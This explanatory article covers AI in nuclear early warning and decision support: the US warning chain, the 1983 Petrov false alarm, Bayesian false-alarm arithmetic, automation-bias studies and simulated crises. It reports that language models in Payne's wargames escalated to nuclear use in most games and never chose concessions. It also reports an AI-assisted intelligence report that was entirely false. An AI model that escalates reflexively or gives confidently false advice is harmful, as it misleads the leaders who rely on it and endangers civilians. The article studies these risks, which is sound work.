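# Darya Dolzikova and AI in nuclear command, control and early warning

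## Who Darya Dolzikova is and what she has published on AI and nuclear weapons

Darya Dolzikova is a Senior Research Fellow in the Proliferation and Nuclear Policy programme at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank in London. She works mainly on Iran's nuclear programme, military threats to nuclear facilities and nuclear deterrence in Europe. Artificial intelligence in nuclear command, control and early warning is a related subject, covering software that could help a state detect a missile attack, judge whether the attack is real and advise the leader who has to respond. Nuclear-armed states have automated parts of that work for decades, and researchers disagree about how much more they can safely automate.

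Her RUSI staff page, *Darya Dolzikova*, lists the Iranian nuclear programme and military threats to nuclear facilities as her particular expertise. It also lists work on the spread of nuclear weapons, the use of sanctions to slow that spread, and Russia's role in global civil nuclear supply chains. Her European Leadership Network profile, also titled *Darya Dolzikova*, adds nuclear deterrence, the role of British nuclear weapons in Euro-Atlantic security, and Russian nuclear thinking. An older RUSI profile, from her time as a Research Fellow, mentions nuclear safety in Ukraine and how Iran and North Korea evade sanctions. Before RUSI, she managed government relations and policy development at Canada's national aerospace industry association. She has also worked in due diligence and on defence issues in Canada's Parliament, and has a master's degree in security studies from Georgetown University.

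None of these profiles mentions AI. Searches of the web, news coverage and podcasts found no article, report or interview in which she discusses AI or automation in nuclear decisions. She may still have given a view in a publication the searches missed, or in evidence to a parliamentary committee, which they did not cover.

RUSI has published other writers on the subject. In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, guest contributor Leo Keay describes using language models to explore how nuclear crises might unfold. Their shared publisher is not evidence that Dolzikova agrees with Keay's argument.

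### Her 2026 commentaries on who controls the weapons

Two of her recent pieces relate to nuclear command in the political sense of which government has authority over which weapons. On 10 September 2026, she and her RUSI colleague Sidharth Kaushal published *British–German Nuclear Cooperation* in response to a report in *The Telegraph* that Germany was considering helping to pay for Britain's nuclear deterrent. The German government denied that it was in talks about financing Trident, Britain's submarine-launched missile programme.

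Dolzikova and Kaushal worry that if Germany paid a meaningful share of the cost of Britain's nuclear force, it would over time expect London to consult it about the force, and part of the programme would depend on decisions by future German governments and parliaments. They do not think the money would give Germany a formal veto over the use of British weapons. According to the newspaper, Germany would not seek authority to launch them, and Britain would keep independent operational control. Dolzikova and Kaushal prefer other kinds of burden-sharing, along with closer coordination of nuclear and conventional deterrence.

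Seven weeks later, in *Operation Rummy*, Dolzikova wrote about the first joint Franco-British nuclear air exercise. On 20 and 21 October, British Typhoon fighters escorted French Rafales from an airbase in north-eastern France to the Mediterranean for a simulated long-range nuclear strike. She argues that escorting a real strike would make Britain a target for retaliation, and that rehearsing the escort therefore shows an ability, and perhaps a willingness, to bear that risk.

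She also distinguishes the French chain of command, in which crews carry sovereign French weapons, from NATO's nuclear mission, in which British crews would carry American B61 bombs under the alliance's Supreme Allied Commander Europe. Joint Franco-British nuclear planning and targeting is possible in theory, but she considers it a remote prospect for now.

### How a warning reaches a leader, and where AI could enter

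Political authority determines who may order the use of nuclear weapons. That person depends on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, procedures, sensors and links through which a state detects an attack, decides on a response and sends orders to its nuclear forces.

AI outside NC3 also affects nuclear risk. In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) treat NC3 as one of three areas of risk. The other two are non-nuclear weapons that use AI and the nuclear balance, including whether a state's forces could survive a first strike and retaliate.

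Rautenbach (2022) notes in *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control* that nuclear weapons systems have used automation and basic AI for decades. Machine learning, in which software learns its rules from data instead of following rules written by a programmer, is new. Rautenbach thinks it could reduce human error and bias in a crisis, but warns that its limitations, if unaddressed, could raise the chance of nuclear use "subtly and without warning". The Nuclear Threat Initiative writes in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026) that AI is already being integrated into nuclear systems, ahead of the safety and security frameworks needed to manage it.

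The United States has disclosed more about its NC3 than most nuclear powers, so an American warning is the easiest to follow. It starts when satellites detect the bright infrared plume of a rocket under power, usually within a minute or two of launch. Software already does some of the sorting at this stage. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, an article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation in Washington, describes existing US systems as semi-automated, with machines detecting and tracking possible launches and human operators interpreting the data.

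Newer AI could be used first to analyse sensor readings. Agahi's example is a program that Northrop Grumman, a US defence contractor, was developing for the Space Force in 2024. It uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether the object is likely to be a missile, and is meant to reduce false tracks. Other software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or look for odd readings that point to a broken sensor. A program can do all these fairly narrow jobs well without being able to explain why a rocket was launched. Agahi thinks that explanation depends on a political and military context that AI systems may lack.

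Large ground radars, one of them at RAF Fylingdales in Yorkshire, detect the missile next, once it has risen above their horizon. The US looks for agreement between two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, because whatever causes a false reading from an infrared satellite will probably not cause one from a radar at the same moment. Officers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command, the joint US–Canadian warning organisation based in Colorado, then assess how likely it is that an attack is under way.

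Data fusion means combining reports from several sources into one assessment, and the Pentagon is seeking AI that does it. In September 2026 its Defense Innovation Unit, which buys technology from commercial companies, invited proposals for a *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*. The software should take in live video, satellite imagery, radar, other sensor feeds and classified intelligence reports, and show an operator the result within five seconds of the data arriving, ideally two. It must attach a confidence score to its outputs and show where the underlying data came from.

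The call leaves the human role open, asking for alerts that work with an analyst in the loop, with a human "on the loop" (someone who supervises and can step in), or in automated workflows. A second output would go directly to other machines to drive automated command and control. This does not prove that the Pentagon wants such a system for nuclear decisions, since the call covers space and missile threats in general without naming NC3, and Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, reported it as a missile defence story. But missile defence and nuclear warning share many satellites and radars, so a fusion tool built for one would need little new data to serve the other.

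If the officers judge the threat serious, the president joins an emergency conference. The president has sole authority to order the use of US nuclear weapons, and advisers can object but cannot veto the decision. The president can choose from response options that military planners drew up in advance. A third use for AI is therefore decision support, in which software summarises the situation, or suggests and compares options, for the decision-maker.

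New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* argues that such tools should be judged by whether they would improve on the present process, whatever their flaws in absolute terms, and concludes that more of them could be a good thing. Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people judge risk, and Herbert Lin, a scholar of security and technology at Stanford University, are much more worried. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026), they argue that current AI could amplify leaders' blind spots, speed up escalation and overwhelm decision-makers with information during a crisis.

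These positions are hard to weigh against each other because the baseline needed to compare them is secret. The New Paradigms Forum article concedes that the public knows very little about the options a president would see during an attack warning.

Once the president has chosen and proved their identity with a code, the order goes to the forces as a short encrypted message. Communications are a fourth place where AI could be used. Software could route an order around damaged or jammed links, or watch the network for intruders, but it would also give intruders something new to attack. An article in *War on the Rocks*, an online defence magazine, points out that hostile states or other groups could exploit vulnerable computer systems to try to start a nuclear war between their enemies.

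The last step is launch. Crews check the message against codes they already hold and, in an underground missile control centre, turn their keys together. Handing this step to a machine is what alarms people most. The Soviet Union built a partial precedent, Dead Hand, in the 1980s in case an attack killed its leaders. By most accounts, once someone had switched it on, it checked for signs of nuclear explosions and for a loss of contact with the high command, then passed launch authority to a small crew in a bunker, who had the final say.

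Dead Hand followed fixed rules that its designers could read. *War on the Rocks* contrasts it with a launch system built on machine learning, whose workings the people relying on it might not understand. No government has announced a plan for such a system, and just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states have said explicitly that they will keep decisions on nuclear use under human control, according to SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute.

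Many possible uses of AI fall outside this path. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025) suggests that AI could make the nuclear enterprise more efficient in operational planning and in predictive maintenance, which means estimating when a part will fail. A bad maintenance forecast can ground a bomber, but it does not reach a president during an alert. "AI in nuclear weapons systems" can therefore describe applications with very different stakes.

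### Launch on warning and the shortage of minutes

How much this matters depends on how quickly a leader must act. Launch on warning is a policy or option of firing nuclear weapons after sensors detect an attack but before it lands.

A missile fired from a Russian land base takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States. One fired from a submarine near the coast may take 15 or fewer. On the longer flight, detecting the launch, confirming it by radar and assembling the conference can take ten minutes or more. Sending the order and launching missiles from their silos takes several more, and those missiles have to be clear before the incoming warheads arrive. Common estimates leave the president ten minutes or less to decide, and the shorter flight may leave almost no time.

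States accept this pressure because they keep missiles in silos, which cannot move and whose coordinates an enemy knows. An enemy gains much less from a surprise attack on the silos if the missiles will be launched before its warheads land, and supporters of launch on warning see this as deterrence.

Critics object that the leader would be acting on sensor data alone, before any explosion had confirmed an attack, and that nobody can call a ballistic missile back. In 1983, Soviet satellites mistook sunlight reflecting off clouds for a missile, according to the Irregular Warfare Center. Critics add that the United States and Russia also have missile submarines at sea, which would survive a strike on the silos and could retaliate later. The two sides disagree about whether the extra deterrence from the silo missiles is worth the risk of launching on a false alarm.

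Governments differ on whether to plan for launching nuclear weapons before an incoming attack lands. The Biden administration said in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review that the United States kept the ability to launch during an attack but did not rely on it. Russia's published doctrine lists reliable data on a ballistic missile launch against Russia among the conditions for nuclear use. Britain keeps its nuclear missiles on submarines, with at least one always on patrol, so a prime minister could wait for an attack to land and still respond. But Dolzikova and Kaushal point out in their RUSI commentary that the ageing *Vanguard*-class submarines have had to run exceptionally demanding patrols to keep one always at sea.

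For a state that does plan to launch on warning, a tool that saves two minutes of analysis could give the leader two more minutes to think. Software can shorten the time analysts spend collating reports, but it cannot shorten the wait for a missile to rise above a radar's horizon. The only way to avoid that wait is to act on the satellite data alone, which would be more tempting if a program reported very high confidence from the first infrared readings. The European Leadership Network's *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (2025) describes many of AI's risks and benefits in NC3 as heavily interconnected. Speed is a good example, because a fast assessment can give a leader time to check a warning but can also lead them to skip the check.

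## The 1983 Soviet false alarm and what AI would change in early warning

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov had to judge a missile warning that rested on satellite data alone. He was on duty at Serpukhov-15, a bunker near Moscow that monitored the new Oko ("Eye") early-warning satellites. Ground radars gave Soviet leaders up to 15 minutes' warning, as Forden, Podvig and Postol explain in *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000), and the satellites might extend that to 30.

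Petrov described the night thirty years later in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*. A siren sounded and a red screen lit up with the word "launch". The system rated the alert's reliability "highest". A minute later it reported a second missile, then a third, fourth and fifth, and the alert changed from "launch" to "missile strike". Petrov froze for a few seconds, then phoned the duty officer at army headquarters and reported a malfunction. He later put the odds that the alert was real at 50-50, and he knew he was right only after 23 minutes passed without an explosion.

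Petrov had several reasons to doubt the alert. His training had taught him to expect a massive American first strike, and Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* quotes him as saying that people who start a war "don't start it with only five missiles". The satellite system was new, and he found it suspicious that the alert had passed 28 or 29 verification stages so cleanly. Ground radar also could not confirm a launch, according to The Times of Israel's *I realized that I had to make some kind of decision*. That was weaker evidence than it sounds, because a missile from the American interior would have stayed below the Soviet radars' horizon for roughly the first half of its flight.

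Forden and his colleagues' best guess is that sunlight caused the alarm. The satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was almost 32,000 km up, in line with the sun and the missile fields around Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. High clouds there could have reflected sunlight into its infrared sensors, where it would have looked like a rocket plume. Soviet designers had chosen a grazing view of the Earth's edge so that the atmosphere would absorb such reflections, but near the equinox the same angle made them much brighter. In 1984 the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite in a different orbit as a backup, which gave it a second view of the missile fields.

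Pavel Podvig, one of Forden's co-authors and a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, disputes the popular account that Petrov prevented a nuclear war. "Nobody would've pressed the button," he says in Korducki's *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (2025). The alert went up the chain of command automatically, whatever Petrov did, and Podvig says that Soviet leaders would have launched only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Forden, however, thinks the Soviet Union might have launched by mistake if the glare had looked like hundreds of missiles. The case is therefore better evidence of how an officer can handle a warning that a computer reports with high confidence than of how close the world came to war.

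### What AI might improve

Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, an article for the London institute Chatham House, argues that AI can recognise patterns faster than a person and analyse data more fully. Leaders could then have more time to decide and to calm a crisis. Depp and Scharre (2024), of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, also believe in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* that AI could reduce nuclear risk by improving detection, but only if designers combine the speed and precision of machines with human judgement and do not let the machine displace it.

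In September 2026 the Pentagon asked for fusion software that would find patterns human analysts would miss, Peck reports. Its existing tools also struggle to tell apart objects flying close together. The Pentagon wants bidders to show that their products detect, describe and attribute events faster and more accurately than current systems.

*From Earth to Orbit* (2026), by the US weapons manufacturer Lockheed Martin, presents AI as a way to reduce "cognitive burnout" among operators who face too much information. The company sells such systems, but the claim is plausible for people who watch screens through the night.

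Some of these benefits would have done little for Petrov. He was only a few hours into a 12-hour shift, and tiredness did not cause the alarm. Faster data fusion would not have shortened the wait for the radar. Better pattern recognition might have mattered, if the software had learned to recognise sunlight on clouds.

The Pentagon is adopting AI faster in other areas than in early warning. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, a review of their earlier argument, write that AI for nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although efforts to use it in NC3 cybersecurity continue. AI may enter early warning sooner through missile defence. Senior US military leaders see a key role for AI in the command system of Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar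 Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making*.

### How likely an attack is once the alarm has sounded

An alarm from a given system means different things on a quiet day and in a crisis. A simple example with invented numbers shows why.

Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on an ordinary day is 1 in 10 million. A warning system detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 day in 100,000, or about once in 274 years. That rate is generously low, since American command posts had serious false alarms in November 1979 and twice in June 1980. Over 10 million days, there would be about 100 false alarms and, on average, one real attack. An alarm would therefore have only about a 1% chance of being real.

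Bayes' rule gives the general formula. Let *p* be the chance of an attack before the alarm, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. Then:

chance of attack after an alarm = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

If a crisis raises *p* to 1 in 1,000, the same alarm means a 99% chance of attack, even though the sensor is no better. The table adds a second sensor with the same error rates.

| Invented case | Chance of attack before the alarm | Chance after the alarm |
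|---|---|---|
| One sensor, ordinary day | 1 in 10 million | about 1% |
| One sensor, crisis | 1 in 1,000 | about 99% |
| Two independent sensors agree, ordinary day | 1 in 10 million | about 99.9% |
| Two sensors agree, but 1% of the first one's false alarms also fool the second | 1 in 10 million | about 50% |
| Two sensors agree, but half of the first one's false alarms also fool the second | 1 in 10 million | about 2% |

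Two independent sensors would both be wrong on the same day only once in 10 billion days, so their agreement is strong evidence. But if they share even a small weakness, their agreement loses most of its value as evidence. This is why the United States checks satellites against radars, and why the second Soviet viewing angle was worth the expense.

A data-fusion program therefore has to account for which of its sources can fail together. Ten feeds that pass through one faulty computer provide little more evidence than one feed. A single confidence score can hide this problem. The operator needs to see which sensors support the alarm, which do not, and which could not have detected anything yet. Petrov's 28 or 29 verification stages may have had the same flaw. If they all used readings from one satellite, passing them proved much less than the "highest" rating suggested.

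The program also needs a value for *p*. There have been no nuclear missile attacks from which to calculate one, so a person has to choose it or the software has to infer it from intelligence about the crisis. If the software raised *p* during a tense week, it could rate a glitch as a near-certain attack when it would have dismissed the same glitch on a quiet day.

Petrov's reasoning about the five missiles fits the same arithmetic. An all-out first strike would probably involve hundreds, so a report of five was far more likely to be a fault than the attack he had trained for. He used information that the reliability rating apparently left out.

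### Unfamiliar crises and deceptive data

The example assumes that the false-alarm rate stays the same in a crisis, but it may not. Messmer points out that little data exists on nuclear crises, which are rare and depend heavily on the history of the states involved. Engineers can train software on missile tests, space launches and simulations, but a model that performs well on those may give wrong results when two governments put their forces on alert. If false alarms became a hundred times as common in the crisis, the 99% in the table would fall to about 50%, but a program using an error rate estimated from peacetime data would still report 99%.

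A real launch can also be harmless. In January 1995, Russian radar technicians tracked a large rocket that Norwegian and American scientists had launched to study the northern lights. It looked to them like a US Trident missile meant to blind Russian radars with a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had activated his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Forden thinks the briefcase's display must have shown no massive attack, because Russian satellites were still watching the American missile fields. Even if a classifier had correctly identified the object as a rocket, the Russians could have been just as worried about its purpose.

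Machine learning also makes errors harder to trace because a trained model stores what it has learned as a vast set of numbers, which, as Lin explains, people generally cannot turn into rules they understand. This matters most before a crisis, when engineers are testing the system for blind spots. An officer with only a few minutes would not be reading code anyway, and would do better to look at the sensor data.

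Lin illustrates how fusion could go wrong with an American false alarm. On 9 November 1979, someone loaded a realistic training tape into a computer that ran the US warning system, and displays at several command posts showed a massive Soviet attack. Lin argues that an AI integrating all the sensor information would almost certainly have treated the attack as real, because such a tape reproduces the data that a real attack would generate. But according to Forden, officers cancelled the alert within minutes, after reviewing the raw satellite data and checking with the radars, which showed nothing. An AI connected directly to the sensors might therefore have exposed the mistake, though one that received its data through the contaminated computer would have been fooled.

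An enemy could try to do deliberately what the tape did by accident. Depp and Scharre ask whether the United States should guard against such "spoofing" by requiring two AI systems, with different algorithms and different training data, to agree. This would help against a trick that exploits a quirk of one model. It would help much less if the enemy had corrupted the data before it reached either system, because the same bad data could mislead both.

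### Automation bias

Every safeguard so far depends on somebody questioning the machine's output. Automation bias is the tendency to accept that output without checking it enough. It can lead people to act on a wrong alert, or to miss a danger because no alert has sounded.

American officers had a chance to disregard a false warning in June 1980. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) uses declassified documents to reconstruct what they did. At 2:25 a.m. on 3 June, a display at Strategic Air Command, which ran the US bomber force, showed two missiles coming from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. About two minutes after the first reading, the duty controller ordered bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines.

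No sensor had detected anything, and staff at the command posts could see some of the satellite and radar data themselves. The alert still lasted 33 minutes, during which an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. A 47-cent chip had caused it by inserting 2s at random into a message giving the number of incoming missiles. Three days later, while engineers were trying to reproduce the fault, the false numbers returned and the crews went back to their bombers.

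Podvig concludes that having a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything", since the operators gave a lot of weight to random numbers that their own sensors contradicted. But the evidence for automation bias is mixed. A report to the Senate found that all the command posts had become convinced the data were wrong, and starting an engine is a precaution that a crew can reverse. The officers seem to have followed their checklists more than they believed their screens. Software of the kind Agahi describes, which looks for signs of faulty equipment, might have caught the mismatch within seconds, but so might a much simpler program that compared the displays with the sensors.

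Experiments provide more controlled evidence, though from easier tasks. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants tried to identify an aircraft, received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The experiment also varied how competent the adviser sounded. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most.

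*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who took the same test in May 2025, with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets were better at judging when to trust the algorithm. This is encouraging, but the researchers say they cannot prove that military training was the reason. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets they invited finished the survey. It took a median of 12 minutes and earned a little course credit, and a cadet who misidentifies an aircraft in it is under much less pressure than an officer who thinks missiles are on their way.

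Training can also fail in practice. US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three people. Depp and Scharre note that humans were in the loop both times but did not fully understand the automated systems they were supposed to control. Changing how alerts are worded might help a little. They suggest that an alert reading "fueling" would prompt an analyst to look for more evidence, while "preparing to launch" states a conclusion that the sensors may not support.

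Teaching officers to distrust computers would also be dangerous. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues recount that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. Officers need to know when a machine is likely to be wrong, which is hard to learn when it almost never makes mistakes.

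### Whether Petrov would have doubted a better system

Kahn and colleagues cite a finding by Lyell and Coiera that people make significantly more automation-bias errors with a system that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) similarly notes that false alarms have often damaged people's trust in automation more than missed detections have. Most of those studies used difficult detection tasks, and one that used easy mistakes found that false alarms and missed detections had similar effects. If the pattern holds for missile warning, operators would greatly trust a system with very few false alarms, and would be more likely to believe its next one.

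Petrov doubted Oko partly because it was new. If it had given correct readings for forty years, he would not have had that reason, and he might have found the 28 or 29 clean checks reassuring. He would still have had his best argument, that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles. But that argument depended on luck, since the clouds could have made Oko report a more convincing number of missiles.

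The Irregular Warfare Center contends that the systems now going into service in all nine nuclear-armed states are faster, more confident and more opaque than Petrov's console. This is difficult to check because, according to Lin, the public does not know how any country uses AI for any particular task in nuclear command and control.

A good reply to the worry about trust is that a better system might never have raised the alarm. Engineers can calculate when the sun, a satellite and a missile field will line up, and by 2000 Russia had more than 15 years of records of natural phenomena that could mislead its sensors. Software trained on those records should handle sunlit clouds well. In 1983 it would have had much less training data, because the satellites had been in service for only about a year and may never have been in that alignment before.

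The reply is weaker for faults that nobody has seen yet. After the 1979 alarm, the Pentagon built a separate training facility to keep test tapes out of the live system. The chip failure, seven months after that alarm, was a different kind of fault.

Whether AI makes warning safer depends on how many false alarms it prevents and how readily people believe the rest. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an old system gives ten serious false alarms in a decade and officers accept 5% of them. A new system gives only one, but officers have a 50% chance of accepting it. Both systems average half an accepted false alarm per decade, and both would satisfy a promise to keep a human in control. Militaries could estimate the acceptance rate by slipping convincing false alarms into exercises, provided they kept the fake alarms well away from the live system.

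## Simulated nuclear crises and AI advice to leaders

Petrov had to judge whether an attack was real. A leader in a nuclear crisis also has to guess what the other side will do next and choose a response. Large language models, AI systems trained on text to reason and answer in words, can advise on both. Researchers have begun to test what that advice might be like by having the models play the leaders in simulated crises.

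Payne (2026) ran a widely reported test of this kind at King's College London, described in *AI Arms and Influence*. He used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

### How the models played

Payne loosely modelled the two sides on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced its own move, which could be a bluff, and then chose its actual move. Both sides moved at the same time, picking from a ladder of 30 options that ran from complete surrender, through conventional attacks and nuclear threats, to full strategic nuclear war. A move on the nuclear part of the ladder had a 5–15% chance of an "accident" that made it one to three steps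 more extreme. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

Reports of the results often quote a figure of 95% but attach it to different things. Payne's preprint uses it for two findings. The first is that both sides made nuclear threats or other nuclear signals, such as alerts, in 95% of games (20 of the 21), and at least one side did so in every game. The second is that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of games. The exception to the second finding must be a 40-turn game in which GPT-5.2 played itself and neither side went beyond signalling. The university's announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), may have added to the confusion by using the figure for nuclear signalling in its headline, for threatened strikes in its opening sentence and for tactical use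 in a quotation from Payne.

Moves reached full strategic war only three times. In two of those cases, accidents escalated GPT-5.2's moves beyond what it had chosen. In the third, Gemini chose full strategic war by the fourth turn of a scenario about fear of a first strike.

Across all 21 games, no model chose any of the eight options that ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender, even when it was losing badly. After one side made a nuclear-level move, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

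GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most between scenarios. In open-ended games, it usually stopped short of using nuclear weapons, and it lost every such game against another model. In games with a fixed final turn, it used them every time and won 75%. In one of these games, it showed restraint for 18 turns, then ordered what it described as a "strictly limited" nuclear campaign on the 19th. An accident turned the campaign into full-scale war. Payne cautions that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the effects of other features of those scenarios.

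### What the games can show

The scoring may explain some of the aggression. On each turn, the side with the more extreme move gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two moves, so making a concession mostly meant losing territory. A five-point lead won the game. Fighting wore down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths were not part of the victory conditions.

The accidents added to the escalation. A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that they could only make a move more aggressive and that they happened only at nuclear levels. This matters a great deal for the count of strategic wars, two-thirds of which were accidents, but much less for the unused concessions, which were the models' own choices.

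Payne considers other explanations. The models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. Or the human taboo against using nuclear weapons may be weaker than it looks from past crises between nuclear powers, all of which have ended without nuclear use.

*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) offers the simpler explanation that the models learned from what strategists publish. The classic texts are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written on how to back down or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, since deterrence depends on others believing them. Governments' private doubts rarely reach the training data.

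Panda and Reddie object mainly that a wargame is a way of studying human judgement, while models playing each other produce data about models. They think such games reveal little about how a war between human-led states would unfold. They would rather use AI to write scenarios, suggest an adversary's likely replies to human players and sort through the notes afterwards. Their objection is not based on a belief that AI is weak. In *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War* (2026), Panda writes that existing systems have already crossed important capability thresholds.

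The objection is strong against using Payne's games to predict what Washington or Beijing would do. It offers less reassurance to a government that wants a model's advice, because that government needs to know how the model tends to behave. If the model's training data contain decades of exaggerated resolve, its advice may be exaggerated too.

Payne did not run the same games with human players, so there is no human rate to compare with his 95%. He cites a 2024 experiment by Lamparth and colleagues that compared models with national security experts in a US–China crisis. According to his summary, the models were significantly more aggressive.

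OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since replaced all three models Payne tested, as he expected. He asks whether the same patterns will persist in later generations. There is some evidence that the patterns predate the models he tested. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* cites a 2024 Stanford simulation in which older versions of ChatGPT and Claude, and Meta's Llama 2, also readily escalated. But the two simulations had different rules, and neither can show how a newer model would behave.

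Leo Keay's article for RUSI's UK Project on Nuclear Issues describes a more realistic set-up. He gives a model a body of doctrine, historical cases and wargaming insights, and makes it explicitly weigh escalation against restraint. He then runs it hundreds of times on a US–China war over Taiwan in 2030 and a wider war that includes Russia in 2035. In his simulations, nuclear use tends to begin when a side is about to lose the conventional war in a region, well before its own survival is in doubt. The strikes are usually limited, and most wars end in stalemate, a pause or hard bargaining.

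Keay's results partly match Payne's, since Payne's models also used battlefield weapons far more readily than they chose all-out war. Keay adds that human tabletop exercises led him to similar conclusions, but he had fed insights from wargames into the model, which weakens this support. He sees the simulations as a way to explore how a crisis might develop, with humans making every decision, and warns that refusing such tools would leave strategists relying on a handful of historical cases.

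### How advice can change a leader's choice

Payne does not expect models to get launch authority either. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," he told Axios. He is concerned about decision support, where models already advise human strategists and shape their discussions. SIPRI sorts decision-support systems by whether they describe a situation, predict what will happen or recommend an action. The layout and wording of even a purely descriptive system can push a leader towards escalation.

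Slovic and Lin describe in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* an experiment in which nearly 3,000 American adults considered a hypothetical ground war with Iran. The United States could win by fighting on, or end the war sooner, with no more American troops killed, by launching a nuclear strike on a city. The strike was supported by 31.6% of participants who read that it would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6% of those who read that it would kill 2 million. Slovic and Lin call this psychic numbing, meaning that people's feelings don't keep pace with the number of victims.

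Participants then saw both strikes side by side, one killing 100,000 people and the other 2 million. Support for the larger strike fell to 5.1%, but support for using one or the other rose to 40%, as the smaller one looked moderate by comparison.

The experiment involved no AI, and its participants were survey respondents rather than presidents. But they saw explicit casualty estimates, so more accurate information would not have removed the effect. The result also suggests that a longer list of options is not always safer, which is a problem for the Pentagon's current review, since it seeks to give the president "more options" for nuclear use in a crisis. But a shorter list could hide concessions from the leader, for example if a model with the tendencies Payne found ranked 30 possible responses and displayed only the top three.

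Software can also make a guess look like a measurement. SIPRI notes that AI may be good at predicting where a ballistic missile will land, which depends on physics, but much worse at inferring what a government intends. On a screen, a 70% chance that a missile will hit a base and a 70% chance that a government will order an attack would look equally reliable.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 participants were given difficult questions designed so that the AI's advice was wrong. Participants could always decline to answer, but those with access to AI almost never did, even when the advice appeared without their asking. They were right about a third as often as people without AI and nearly twice as confident. Rewards for accuracy and penalties for mistakes reduced the effect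 but did not remove it. A president has much stronger reasons to be careful, and advisers who can disagree, but the finding still matters because "we don't know yet" can be the most useful thing to say in a crisis.

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a US intelligence report warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, writes that the US military was preparing to board the ship, and had planes in the air, before anyone discovered that the report was entirely false. One of CNN's sources believed that it "almost started a war".

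The public does not know how the analyst used AI, or how the error came to light. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad analysts have always left uncertainty out of their reports. She thinks AI makes it much easier for them to feel confident and much harder to see where the data came from.

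Giving leaders more information may not help. Slovic and Lin point out that AI can produce warnings, images and reports faster than anyone can absorb them. Under that pressure, leaders can focus on an immediate aim, such as saving troops, and neglect consequences that are harder to picture, such as famine after a nuclear war. In one of their examples, AI correctly detects that mobile missile launchers are moving, and a worried official interprets the movement as sinister. A good summary would give leaders less to read, but the designers of the summarising software would then influence what it left out.

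Misleading advice is most dangerous where one person can decide to use nuclear weapons. According to SIPRI, France, Russia and the United States give a single leader that authority, while China may require a collective decision. SIPRI suggests that several layers of human authorisation could catch both technical failures and errors of judgement, but each layer takes time.

### Whether faster analysis gives leaders more time

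For a leader who intends to launch before an attack lands, decision time is whatever the other steps leave over:

decision time = flight time − time to detect and assess − time to send the order and launch

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, assessment takes 12 and launching takes 8. The leader has 10 minutes to decide. Software that cuts the assessment to 8 minutes gives the leader 14. If the opponent then deploys a missile that arrives in 24 minutes, the leader has 8 minutes, which is less than the original 10.

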